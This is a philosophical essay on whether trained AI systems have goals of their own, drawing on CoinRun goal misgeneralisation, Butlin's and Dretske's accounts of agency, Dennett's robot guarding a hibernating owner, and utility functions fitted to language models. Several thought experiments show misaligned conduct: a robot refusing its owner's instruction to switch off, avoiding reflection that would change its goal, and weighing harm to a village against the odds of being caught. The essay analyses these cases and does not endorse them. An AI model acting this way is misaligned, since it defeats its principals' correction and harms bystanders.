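The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system like this one but is not what the system seeks. *Two notions of a goal* disputes part of this view, which it describes as reward carving grooves into a system's dispositions. Whenever the program gets reward, training strengthens whatever in the network led up to it. In CoinRun this would include ways of recognising a monster, timing a jump and heading right. If nothing in the network represented reward, training had no pursuit of reward to strengthen.

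Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward, such as reaching the right-hand wall, as it does for getting reward. Selecting programs that get a lot of reward therefore need not produce programs that seek it. Similarly, natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, but people mostly care about things like food and love, a comparison that Langosco and colleagues also make. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it tries every action in every situation many times, which no learner in a complicated world can do.

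CoinRun fits Turner's view well, since the program ran past the only thing that would have given it reward. *Two notions of a goal* accepts that systems don't usually learn to pursue reward as such, but argues that reward is still a goal in another sense. It separates target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, which the agent uses to measure a state's value. An agent that never stops learning needs a common measure to weigh what it can get now against what it might find out.

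Suppose a learner can open one of two doors each turn. The left door always gives a reward of 5. The right door gives either 10 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. If the learner has only one turn, both doors have an expected value of 5. If it has ten turns, it should try the right door first. Half the time it will get 10 on every turn, for a total of 100. Otherwise it will get nothing on the first turn and then 5 on each of the other nine by switching to the left door, for a total of 45. The average is 72.5, compared with 50 for always choosing the left door. To explain why the number of turns matters, we have to mention the total reward.

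This shows that the learning process can be organised around reward. Turner can accept that, since the process differs from the policy it produces. Kenton and colleagues made a similar distinction when they counted a thermostat and its engineer together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The CoinRun program was no longer learning during the test, so only its policy determined what it did.

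The strongest reply concerns systems that plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's view and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Turner's argument is about methods, like the one that trained the CoinRun program, that adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) describes a different kind of algorithm, called R-Max. It keeps one table of which situation follows from each action and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. It then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. A system that plans this way chooses its actions for the reward it expects from them.

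This seems to limit Turner's claim. But even R-Max aims at situations with high numbers in its table. If somebody disconnected the reward, R-Max would still head for the coin until it corrected the table. To aim at the reward signal itself, it would need a model in which its actions can influence the signal.

### The designer's preferences and the learner's

The reward hypothesis equates goals with maximising reward but does not specify whose goals it means. Bowling and colleagues therefore distinguish *subjective* goals from *objective* ones. Subjective goals are the learner's own preferences about what it observes and does, so it could work out the reward for itself. Objective goals are the preferences of a designer, who provides the reward and may observe more than the learner does. These goals can be as arbitrary as any other preference, since "objective" here means only that they come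 from outside the learner.

Their theorem covers both cases. If a designer's preferences over what the designer observes satisfy the five axioms, some reward expresses those preferences. This includes the dislike of risk that no reward based only on the learner's latest step could capture. The designer can express it by keeping a record of earlier results and making the reward depend on that record.

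In CoinRun, a case of objective goals, the reward expressed exactly what the designers wanted, but the program still learned to do something else. For objective goals, the theorem identifies which preferences a designer can express as a reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner trained on this reward will come to have those preferences. Whether a goal chosen by somebody else can be a system's own is a further question, which arises only once the system has the goal.

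Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg found in 2010 that learners with limited experience or computing power often achieve more of the designer's goal when they are trained on a reward that differs from that goal. Suppose the designer only wants the program to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is ten steps to the right. The program picks each move by adding up the rewards over the next two steps. If only the coin gives reward, every direction scores 0 and the program wanders about. If the designer also gives 0.1 for every step to the right, going right scores 0.2, so the program goes right and eventually reaches the coin.

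The extra reward for going right becomes a disadvantage when the coin is on the left, because it leads the program away from the coin. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The reward in Langosco and colleagues' experiment contained no such mixture, but the program still behaved as though it had been rewarded for going right.

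### Rats that no longer like the food

On the account of agency, an agent acts *because* it expects its action to raise value. The critic does make predictions, and they can be quite detailed. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a similarly trained program on Crafter, a survival game, by changing one feature of the program's observations at a time. The value estimate reflected that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and that the value of water depends on how much the character has drunk. But in a system of this kind the actor chooses its moves without using the critic's estimates, and at the end wall in CoinRun it moved away from where the critic's estimate was highest. The critic's expectations help explain how the actor came to behave as it does, but not why it makes a particular move.

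Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on an expectation. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after they ate this food, until those rats no longer wanted it. When the rats were put back with the lever, which now delivered no food, those that had come to dislike the food pressed less than the others. They could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because no food came. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

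Rats with much more training, however, kept pressing even though the food now repelled them. Their pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

Both patterns have counterparts in reinforcement learning. A system that plans with a model works out the value of pressing from its parts:

EV(press) = P(food given press) × U(food)

If pressing brings food nine times in ten and the food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. When illness lowers the value of the food to −1, a system with a model immediately values pressing at −0.9. A system without a model may instead store a single number, 0.9, for pressing. The illness happened away from the lever, so it doesn't change this number. The number does fall during the test, because pressing no longer brings food. If each press without food lowers it by a tenth of its current value, it will be about 0.53 after five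 presses. But it falls in the same way for a rat that still likes the food, so stored numbers can't explain why one group pressed less than the other.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung also matches goal-directed control with particular forms of model-based learning, and habits with particular forms of model-free learning. Dung thinks habits still show a preference between states of the world, so they count as goal-directed in a minimal sense, but only planning makes behaviour directly sensitive to how valuable an outcome is.

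Suppose we changed CoinRun so that the coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding them. The program has no obvious place where it stores the coin's value separately from what to do in each situation, so we couldn't enter the new value directly. We would have to turn its training back on and have it play many more games under the new rule. The rats with the extra training are similar in this respect. With R-Max, we could change one number in a table and it would avoid the coin on its next move.

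The comparison isn't conclusive, because a network may learn to plan internally even if nobody built a planner into it. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address this. But a program that planned its route to the coin would not have run past it, so any planning must have been for something else. On the evidence so far, the program probably runs right because running right led to reward in training. If so, it isn't acting on an expectation, and it has no goal under the mechanistic version of the account.

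### Dretske on learning and agency

That conclusion may seem too harsh. The program's movements are not arbitrary, since it makes them because of what similar movements once led to. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a history of this kind is exactly what makes something an agent. In Butlin's summary, a piece of behaviour is an action, in Dretske's view, if it meets three conditions:

- The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
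- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it. The bird happens to peck at one and likes the taste, and after a while this state makes it peck. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, or is a simple belief that there are some. It causes the pecking because of what it represents, since the bird would never have learned the connection if the state had not correlated with pellets. This gives the "because" in the account of agency a clear meaning that does not require the bird to calculate anything at the time.

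A thermostat does not qualify because, although it has a state that correlates with the temperature and makes it switch on the heater, it didn't learn to do this. Dretske also discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that evolution or a designer can set up the same connection, and asked why learning should be required. Butlin replies that otherwise plants and simple devices would count as agents, and adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He admits that a full defence would need more.

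Butlin has a different objection, that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its trainers showed it an image, compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make the correct answer more likely. After many repetitions, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda", and the network learned to connect the pattern to that answer because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it seems to pursue nothing. Butlin compares it to the heart, which has a function but is not an agent.

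### Butlin's revision

Butlin concludes that an agent must learn in a way that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the contribution an output makes to later success. The learning process must use information about how the system's outputs affect what it encounters next, and its function must be to increase some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the trainer supplies the right answer for each image, and the program's answer has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only a reward and the next situation, which depends partly on what it did. It has to discover when an action that earns nothing now is the only way to reach a large reward later.

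Butlin explains how with Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, the method moves the estimate for the action just taken in the direction of an error:

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor, say 0.9. Suppose a character in a game can pick up 3 points on the ground, which ends the game, or jump onto a ledge, which earns nothing but leads to a coin worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, and we assume each update corrects the whole error. The first time the character goes forward from the ledge and gets the coin, the estimate for going forward rises to 10. The next time it jumps onto the ledge, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for jumping rises to 9. Since 9 is more than 3, the program will now jump because of what jumping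 leads to, even if it keeps no record of which situation comes next.

On this view, a program remains an agent after its training ends, because its history still explains what it does. The CoinRun program therefore counts as an agent even in the test, when it can no longer learn. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds a higher grade of agency for systems that use a model to search ahead, which can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

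### Testing the line

A second program could use supervised learning to copy the CoinRun program's moves exactly in every level. Butlin holds that only the original would be an agent, because only the original's learning process was sensitive to the effects of its moves. He accepts the consequence that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first either.

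If the two networks ended up with identical weights, no test could distinguish them, so calling only one of them an agent wouldn't help us predict what either will do. The distinction would matter if they went on learning. If the ledge stopped leading to the coin, the original could discover this by playing, while the copy would need someone to show it better moves. This is a good reason to distinguish the two training processes, but a weaker reason to say that only one of two identical finished programs is an agent.

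Butlin also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with different average payouts. These systems' choices don't affect what they face next, so they have no use for instrumental value. But a bandit player could separately learn which machine gives out which food and how much it likes each food. If one food made it ill, it would immediately avoid the machine that gives out that food. This player would pass Adams and Dickinson's test and fail Butlin's, whereas the CoinRun program seems to do the reverse. Butlin says that he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. But it is hard to see why a system that chooses an action for its expected result should be less of an agent because the result arrives in one step.

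Dung agrees with Butlin that an agent's sensitivity to instrumental value must be learned, because a system that hasn't learned it isn't flexible enough. This requirement excludes a program that searches for the best route using a model supplied by its programmer, even though the program predicts outcomes, values them and selects actions accordingly, which is all the mechanistic version requires. The argument from flexibility is plausible for a robot that follows a fixed route through a single maze, but less so for a planner that can find its way through any maze as soon as it has the map.

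Butlin's account also has an awkward consequence for the CoinRun program's goal. He holds that actions are outputs that a system has come to produce because they contribute to greater reward. In training, the reward came from the coin and never from the wall. Judged by this history, a program that runs past the coin is failing at its goal, much as a frog fails when it snaps at a black spot that isn't a fly. But if we go by its behaviour in the test, it is succeeding at a different goal, which is to go right. The training history explains what the running was for, but the program's behaviour is a better guide to where it will go in the next level.

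## A robot built to guard its sleeping owner: whether assigned goals can be its own

Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can enter a hibernation capsule that will wake her in 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and she can't count on her distant descendants to provide them. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, considers two solutions. She could put the capsule in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. Or she could put it inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for new sources of energy. Plants use the first strategy and animals use the second.

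She chooses the robot. Since she will be unconscious, it must make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people do the same, it may have to compete with their robots for energy and fresh water, or decide whether to cooperate with them. It will work out lesser goals from its ultimate goal of preserving her. Some of these could lead to century-long projects, and she can't be sure that they will all be wise. Another robot might even persuade hers to put some other mission first.

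This robot fits the expected value account well. Suppose it values her surviving the next hundred years at 1 and her death at 0. If it guards her alone, she has a 90% chance of surviving. A neighbouring robot offers to share its water in return for protection. There is an 80% chance that the neighbour will keep its word, which would raise her chance of survival to 99%, and a 20% chance that it will cheat, which would lower it to 70%. The expected value of the alliance is

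0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.932

so the robot accepts. The sleeper knows nothing about the neighbour or its offer. The thermostat depended on its engineer to adapt when the wiring changed, but here the engineer is asleep and the robot does all the adapting. It also predicts outcomes, values them and selects actions accordingly, as the mechanistic version of the account requires. Yet it values her survival only because she built it to, so many philosophers would say that the goal is hers.

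### The argument that the goal is the owner's

The objection has two premises:

1. Someone else chose the robot's ultimate goal.
2. A goal that someone else chose for a system belongs to whoever chose it.

If both are true, the calculation about the alliance only describes how the robot carries out the sleeper's goal, much as an account of how a lock turns only describes how it serves its owner's wish to keep people out.

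The best-known form of this argument concerns intentionality, or aboutness. The philosopher John Haugeland discussed a distinction between original and derived intentionality. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Dennett gives the example of a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. If its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the machine works as before, but its users now want it to detect the local coin. The same state therefore means that a Panamanian coin is present, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake.

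John Searle holds that human minds have original intentionality, and argued in 1980 that no machine gets it merely by running a program. In his view, a computer's symbols have only the meaning people give them. He allowed that an artefact with the right causal powers, such as an artificial nervous system like ours, could think. Haugeland's distinction doesn't commit anyone to Searle's view of computers, and Dennett counts Haugeland as an ally against Searle. *Artefacts*, a short text on AI and philosophy, explains how the argument extends to goals. Meaning seems to depend on purposes, and a machine's purposes come from us, so its symbols have meaning only in relation to what we want. This would be true even if many generations of machines had designed and built one another, because people would still have made the first ones.

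In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that an AI system can be an agent in a minimal sense, but argues that its goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it. Popa's example is a program that monitors its user's mental health and, when uncertain, overestimates the risk of self-harm. The program may learn which signs to look for, but its designers chose the goal of getting people to seek help, and that goal explains the caution. Any goals the program sets for itself are sub-goals of the designers' goal. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction, by contrast, come from its biology.

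The same reasoning can apply to agency as a whole. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) examines the view that a machine's agency is at most an extension of its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defended a strong version of this view in 1981. She argued that acting requires the ability to form intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking something like "I shall do A" and endorsing it. This requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can supply. Oedipus, for example, could sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he didn't know that he was the killer. Baker held that a computer only transforms its input according to rules, so it only ever has third-person information.

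Berkich replies that this demands too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing from a sabre-toothed tiger might well be too late. On Davidson's account of intention, the caveman only has to want to escape, believe that climbing will help, and climb for that reason. Baker later accepted something similar for a dog that wants its bone and digs where it buried the bone. The dog reasons from its own point of view but needs no concept of itself.

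Berkich also thinks Baker treats every machine like a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disc. Real machines can gather information their programmers never had, and can learn by trial and error. Some run programs that evolved through random changes, so nobody knows how those programs work. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and picked their own routes. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine can only do what its programmer put into it. However, mission control still chose the destinations, just as the sleeper chose what her robot is for, so the objection still applies to ultimate goals.

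### If the sleeper changes her mind

We can test whether the sleeper's goal explains the robot's behaviour by changing what she wants. Suppose she wakes for an hour in 2300, decides that she has lived long enough, and tells the robot to switch off the capsule. Its response depends on exactly what she built it to value.

| What the robot values | Expected value of obeying | Expected value of refusing |
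|---|---|---|
| Her survival | 0 | 0.9 |
| Carrying out her wishes | 1 | 0 |

The robot that values its owner's survival refuses and keeps protecting her, even though she wants to die. Nobody else now has this goal, so the robot can't be pursuing hers. The goal came from her earlier choice but no longer depends on her. The objection fits the other robot better, because its behaviour changes when her wishes do.

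The robot's goal could also change while its owner's stays the same. If another robot persuades it to abandon the capsule, she still wants to survive, but her robot now acts against her. A defender of the objection could call this a malfunction. Popa concludes that people should improve the design when a rover falls into a hole, or when a toy robot learns to run around and injures a child. That seems right about what these machines are for, but a machine can aim at something else. For example, people built the CoinRun program to collect coins, but it ran past them.

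The robot can therefore have a goal that no longer belongs to anyone else. The objection might still be right that this goal isn't truly the robot's own, because of how the robot got it.

### An artificial person

*Artefacts* gives an example that counts against using origin to judge whether a being's goals are its own. Suppose scientists learn to make human beings by biochemical synthesis, with the same kinds of cells and DNA as other people. A woman made this way would presumably have pains, emotions and desires like ours. She would have purposes of her own even though she was an artefact.

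A defender could answer that her makers chose her body and not her goals. But suppose they chose some of her goals too, by arranging her brain so that she would love the cello. When she practises for six hours because she wants to play better, she is the one who wants it, and her makers may not care for music at all. So Premise 2 seems to be false.

This doesn't establish that the robot's goals are its own, since she has feelings and the robot may not. *Artefacts* distinguishes goals of output from goals of satisfaction. If we ask a medical program why it questioned a patient, it may answer that it is testing a hypothesis. If we keep asking, we eventually reach the goal of producing the diagnosis somebody requested. A doctor who asks the patient the same question may also want to relieve suffering, or may find the case fascinating. *Artefacts* suggests that we can ascribe goals to a system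 only in a weak sense if it has no goals of satisfaction.

If so, the robot's problem would be that it lacks feeling, and it would have the same problem if nobody had chosen its goals. The own-good version of the account similarly depends on whether the robot has something to lose, as the bacterium does when it fails to find food. In both cases, the answer depends on what the robot is like now, regardless of who designed it.

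### Whether genes are our sleepers

Dennett replies to Searle in a more surprising way, by arguing that people are in the same position as the robot:

1. Suppose that the robot has only derived intentionality, however clever it is, because it exists to protect the sleeper.
2. Genes can't gather information or act quickly on their own behalf. They depend on bodies, which Richard Dawkins called "survival machines", as the sleeper depends on her robot.
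3. Natural selection produced our bodies and brains because they helped genes to survive. Genes therefore stand to us as the sleeper stands to the robot.
4. Our own intentionality is therefore derived too.

We can ignore the interests of our genes, for example by using contraception, just as the robot can abandon the capsule. Dennett concludes that intentionality can be derived and still be real. If Searle and his supporters accept that our goals are our own despite being derived, they can't reject the robot's goals for being derived.

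Unlike the sleeping owner, genes have no intentions. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight, but selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they made a rhythmic sound. On this view, the reasons for the way organisms are built existed long before anyone could think about them.

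A critic could use this difference to repair the objection. If nobody chose our goals, then nobody has a better claim to them than we do, whereas the sleeper has a claim to the robot's goals. But the cellist's makers chose her goals, and those goals are still her own. Whether someone chose an agent's goals therefore doesn't seem to matter as much as it must for the critic's reply to work.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that the parallel fails for biological reasons. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is supposed to do. For natural selection to play the same role, it must at least help explain why organisms have the traits they have, and some philosophers of biology deny that it does. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives one of two siblings sharper teeth. The other sibling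 dies young, and the survivor has a daughter with sharp teeth too. Mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's teeth, and she would have had them even if the other sibling had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations, but this is controversial.

Nanay finds a further problem even if Neander is right. On Dennett's view, a person's heart is supposed to pump blood because their ancestors' hearts spread by pumping blood. This assumes that all these organs are of the same type. We can't establish that by their shape, because hearts vary between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. We also can't establish it by their descent from the same genes, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share such descent but are different types of organ. If we say instead that hearts are the organs with the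 function of pumping blood, we are using the function to explain itself.

Nanay's argument blocks only Dennett's inference from evolution to the claim that we are like the robot. The cellist case doesn't depend on evolution, so it still counts against premise 2. Nanay doesn't conclude that computers can't think, or that their intentionality differs from ours.

Dretske took a middle position. He thought that agency requires learning, so the robot could acquire purposes of its own through experience but couldn't have them when it was first switched on. Dennett again replied that evolution can do whatever learning does.

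Many people find it hard to accept Dennett's view that there may be no deeper fact about exactly what our own thoughts mean, just as nothing inside the drinks machine settles which coin it is detecting. The same would apply to goals. While the sleeper is alive in a working capsule, we can describe the robot as protecting her or as protecting the capsule. If she died while the capsule kept running, the robot's behaviour would show which description was better. If this never happens, and nothing in the robot's design favours either description, Dennett would say that there is no right answer.

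### Whether the robot could question its goal

Perhaps ownership depends on what the robot can do about its goal rather than on where the goal came from. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two people addicted to a drug. One hates his craving and struggles against it, and when he gives in, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The other is glad to have the craving and wouldn't give it up. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully someone's own when they want it to be the desire that moves them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes impaired control similar to the first addict's, in which people sincerely have the goal of quitting but can't get themselves to do it.

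If we doubt that the robot's goal is its own because its owner chose it, we should not be reassured if the robot also wants to be a robot that guards her. She could have built in this approval too, and would be wise to, since a robot that approved of its mission would be less likely to abandon it.

A more demanding test is whether the robot could reject the goal after thinking about it. A designer could give a system starting values and let the system revise them through reasoning, much as people who grew up praying sometimes stop valuing prayer after thinking about religion. The system might end up with values its designer neither chose nor expected.

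A robot that only maximises expected value has no reason to do this and often has a reason not to. Suppose that in a drought the robot can either keep its water for the capsule or share it with a village of forty people.

| | Keep the water | Share the water |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper's chance of survival | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Each villager's chance of survival | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Expected value if only the sleeper counts | 0.95 | 0.40 |
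| Expected value if everyone counts equally | 20.95 | 38.40 |

At present only the sleeper counts for the robot, so it keeps the water. If it thought about fairness and came to count everyone equally, it would share. But if it can foresee this, it will avoid the subject, because by its present values thinking about fairness would lower the expected value from 0.95 to 0.40. Its ultimate goal can then change only in some other way, such as through a habit of reasoning that it follows without first working out how much the conclusions will lower the expected value.

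In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada uses a related limitation to argue that no reinforcement learning system can be truly responsible for what it does. Suppose a system gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or because it is wrong about where the cheese is, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. If the system is rewarded for something bad, Sripada thinks that intuitively we can't blame it for pursuing that. Unlike one well-known argument against moral responsibility, Sripada's doesn't depend on the assumption that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything we do.

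Some obvious changes to the system don't help. If it sometimes acts at random, it becomes less predictable but no more responsible. If it can choose between several reward functions, it needs a higher standard to choose by, and somebody must fix that standard in advance. Rewarding the system for doing whatever morality requires isn't enough either. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* describes a research trend of treating moral good as one more goal for the user to specify. Such a system might behave very well, but Sripada points out that it could equally have started with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. It might then work out that deceiving people is wrong without this changing what it did.

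The starting point may stop mattering with enough experience, as it does for beliefs. Suppose two people think a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and one is 10% confident that it's biased while the other is 90% confident. After 30 heads in 40 tosses, they should be about 95% and 99.9% confident, so they nearly agree. Sripada answers that their beliefs correspond to a system's learned estimates of value, which experience can also correct, and not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, which the tosses don't change.

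The argument is convincing for a system that has learned to do exactly what its reward function rewards. But "mistakes" here are judged by the reward function. By that standard, the CoinRun program made a mistake when it ignored the coin, even though it was competently pursuing something else. If training often produces systems whose goals differ from their reward functions, the reward function doesn't determine what they can knowingly choose.

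Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires the ability to choose otherwise. In 1969 Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something wrong, unaware that a bystander is ready to force the same decision on him if he hesitates. The man couldn't have chosen otherwise, but the bystander played no part in his decision, so he still seems responsible for it.

### Whether people meet the same standard

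Sripada considers it plausible that people are reinforcement learners too, in which case nobody is truly responsible for anything, but says that whether they are is an open empirical question. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people. According to *We need a field of reward function design*, it is controversial whether the brain works by reinforcement learning, and much of the controversy is about how broadly to define the term.

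Even if we have a reward function, it needn't specify our particular goals. Sripada gives the example of an attachment to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, which grows out of an innate liking for athletic displays and for the company of a father and friends. A child with the same innate likings in another city would probably have supported another team, though neither child chose those likings.

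People also rely on values they already have when they revise their goals. Someone who stops praying because they no longer believe in God is relying on a concern for truth, which they may owe to their parents. If ownership required us to have chosen all our values, nobody's goals would be their own. A weaker requirement is that we can revise some goals in light of others, which makes ownership a matter of degree. Many people's goals meet this requirement, and so would those of a robot that came to care about the villagers by thinking about what it had learned from its alliances. A robot that could never reconsider guarding the sleeper would not meet it, but neither would some human obsessions.

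### Having a goal, owning it and answering for it

The objection conflates whether the robot has the goal, whether the goal is its own, and whether the robot is responsible for pursuing it. These questions can have different answers. A guard dog may have the goal of protecting its owner, but we don't hold it morally responsible. A human bodyguard may protect a client only because the job requires it. If he floods a village to keep the client safe, he is responsible, even though somebody else assigned him the goal.

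Expected value is most useful for deciding whether the robot has the goal. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. An agent represents the world and has goals, and by combining these it can assign expected values to the actions open to it. It selects actions on that basis or by other criteria, plans, learns when results differ from its expectations, and does all this more or less independently. Even a sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef has some of these capacities, and the robot has all of them to a high degree.

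Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination. But they don't regard this as part of the general idea of agency, since people and other natural agents also form and change their ultimate goals. They treat independence as a separate capacity from assigning expected values. The formula for expected value supports this separation, because it includes probabilities and utilities but not their origins. The alliance has an expected value of 0.932 whether the sleeper chose the robot's utilities or a lightning strike produced them by rearranging its circuits. To decide whether the goal is the robot's own, we have to say whether ownership depends on origin, feeling, self-maintenance or the power to revise goals, and then find out whether the robot meets that condition.

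Deciding who is responsible for an AI system's actions requires still more information. Popa argues that only people can be responsible, because people set the system's goals. This view is useful when nobody can follow a system's internal reasoning, since we can still ask whether its designers chose a suitable goal and took proper precautions. Chai and Railton also place responsibility with the producer or the user for the near future, but they think this will become harder to maintain as systems grow more autonomous. For example, a driverless car might pass every safety test and still cause an accident while the person on board was taking due care. They suggest that society could hold AI systems accountable much as it does companies, without assuming that a company has a unified mind or moral feelings.

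Accountability of this kind needs only a system that has goals and can anticipate penalties. Suppose that flooding a village would raise the sleeper's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. The authorities would have a 50% chance of catching the robot, and if they did, they would restrict its power supply, lowering her chance by 20 percentage points. Flooding the village then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.85, which is less than 0.90, so the robot leaves the village alone. The threat works whoever chose the robot's goal, but that doesn't mean the robot would deserve the punishment. It is easier to blame the sleeper, who built a powerful machine and gave it no reason to care about anyone but her.

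## Language models given tasks: stated preferences and what they act for

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast collection of human writing. Levine explains that this training minimises the model's average surprise. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 0.5, its surprise is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and if it gives that token 0.9, its surprise is 0.11. The score doesn't depend on what the text causes in the world, so this training doesn't reward the model for bringing anything about. But people usually write for a purpose, and keeping track of what the writer wants helps the model predict the next line of a grant proposal or a ransom note.

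Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Some also train its personality and values, and in recent years they have added reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Finally, a user gives the finished model a task. The instruction is just more text in the model's input, but it can start a long series of actions. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours.

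If a language model acts because it expects to raise some value, that value could be accurate prediction, the reward it got in training, an outcome it says it prefers, or success at the task it has just received. Most experiments so far concern the last two.

### The model, the character and the system around them

When a chatbot plans a party, at least three things could be the agent planning it. One is the network, which stays the same across conversations. Another is the character its text portrays, such as a helpful assistant. A third is the whole system, including the prompt, memory and tools.

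*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about two philosophical papers, describes a language model on its own as a function from text to text that stores nothing between calls. A language agent adds software that stores memories as text, queries the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions. The software often includes a list of goals in every prompt. In Smallville, a virtual town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, 25 characters worked this way. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected their suggestions and coordinated the event.

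If we deleted that character's memory and list of goals, the planning would stop, although the network would be unchanged. The same network could also run two characters who wanted opposite things. The goal of holding the party therefore belongs more naturally to the whole system than to the network alone. A preference that appears regardless of the prompt would be better evidence of a goal in the network itself.

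The character is a harder case. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a being has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. Puppets and the heroes of novels therefore have none. They think language agents pass this test, because no designer has beliefs about each thing they will do. But the network might be to the character what a novelist is to a hero. If the network has beliefs and desires about what the character should do next, the character fails the test, and we should look for the goals in the network. Otherwise, the network is not like an author, and the character does not fail for this reason.

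Under Butlin's criterion, an agent must have learned to be sensitive to how its outputs contribute to later success. The slides summarise how Butlin applies this criterion to four systems, with different results.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without further training | Borderline | It may or may not learn systematically from the text in its prompt |
| Chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback | Yes, with a reservation | It learns which tokens lead to a good answer, but from single prompts rather than whole conversations |
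| Smallville character | Yes | Its memory, reflection and list of goals let it learn which outputs help |
| Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes | Its design extracts information about what worked and uses it |

The chatbot with feedback training resembles the game character that learned to jump onto a ledge to reach a coin. An opening word gets no reward by itself, but training can reinforce it because of the answer it leads to. The Smallville character and Reflexion can learn while the network's weights stay fixed, because they store what they learn in memory, so the learner in these two cases is the whole system. This is like counting a thermostat and its engineer as one agent, except that the part that adapts runs along with the rest, so nobody has to rewire it.

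### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

The best-known evidence that models have preferences comes from asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

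They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x averages 1, y averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

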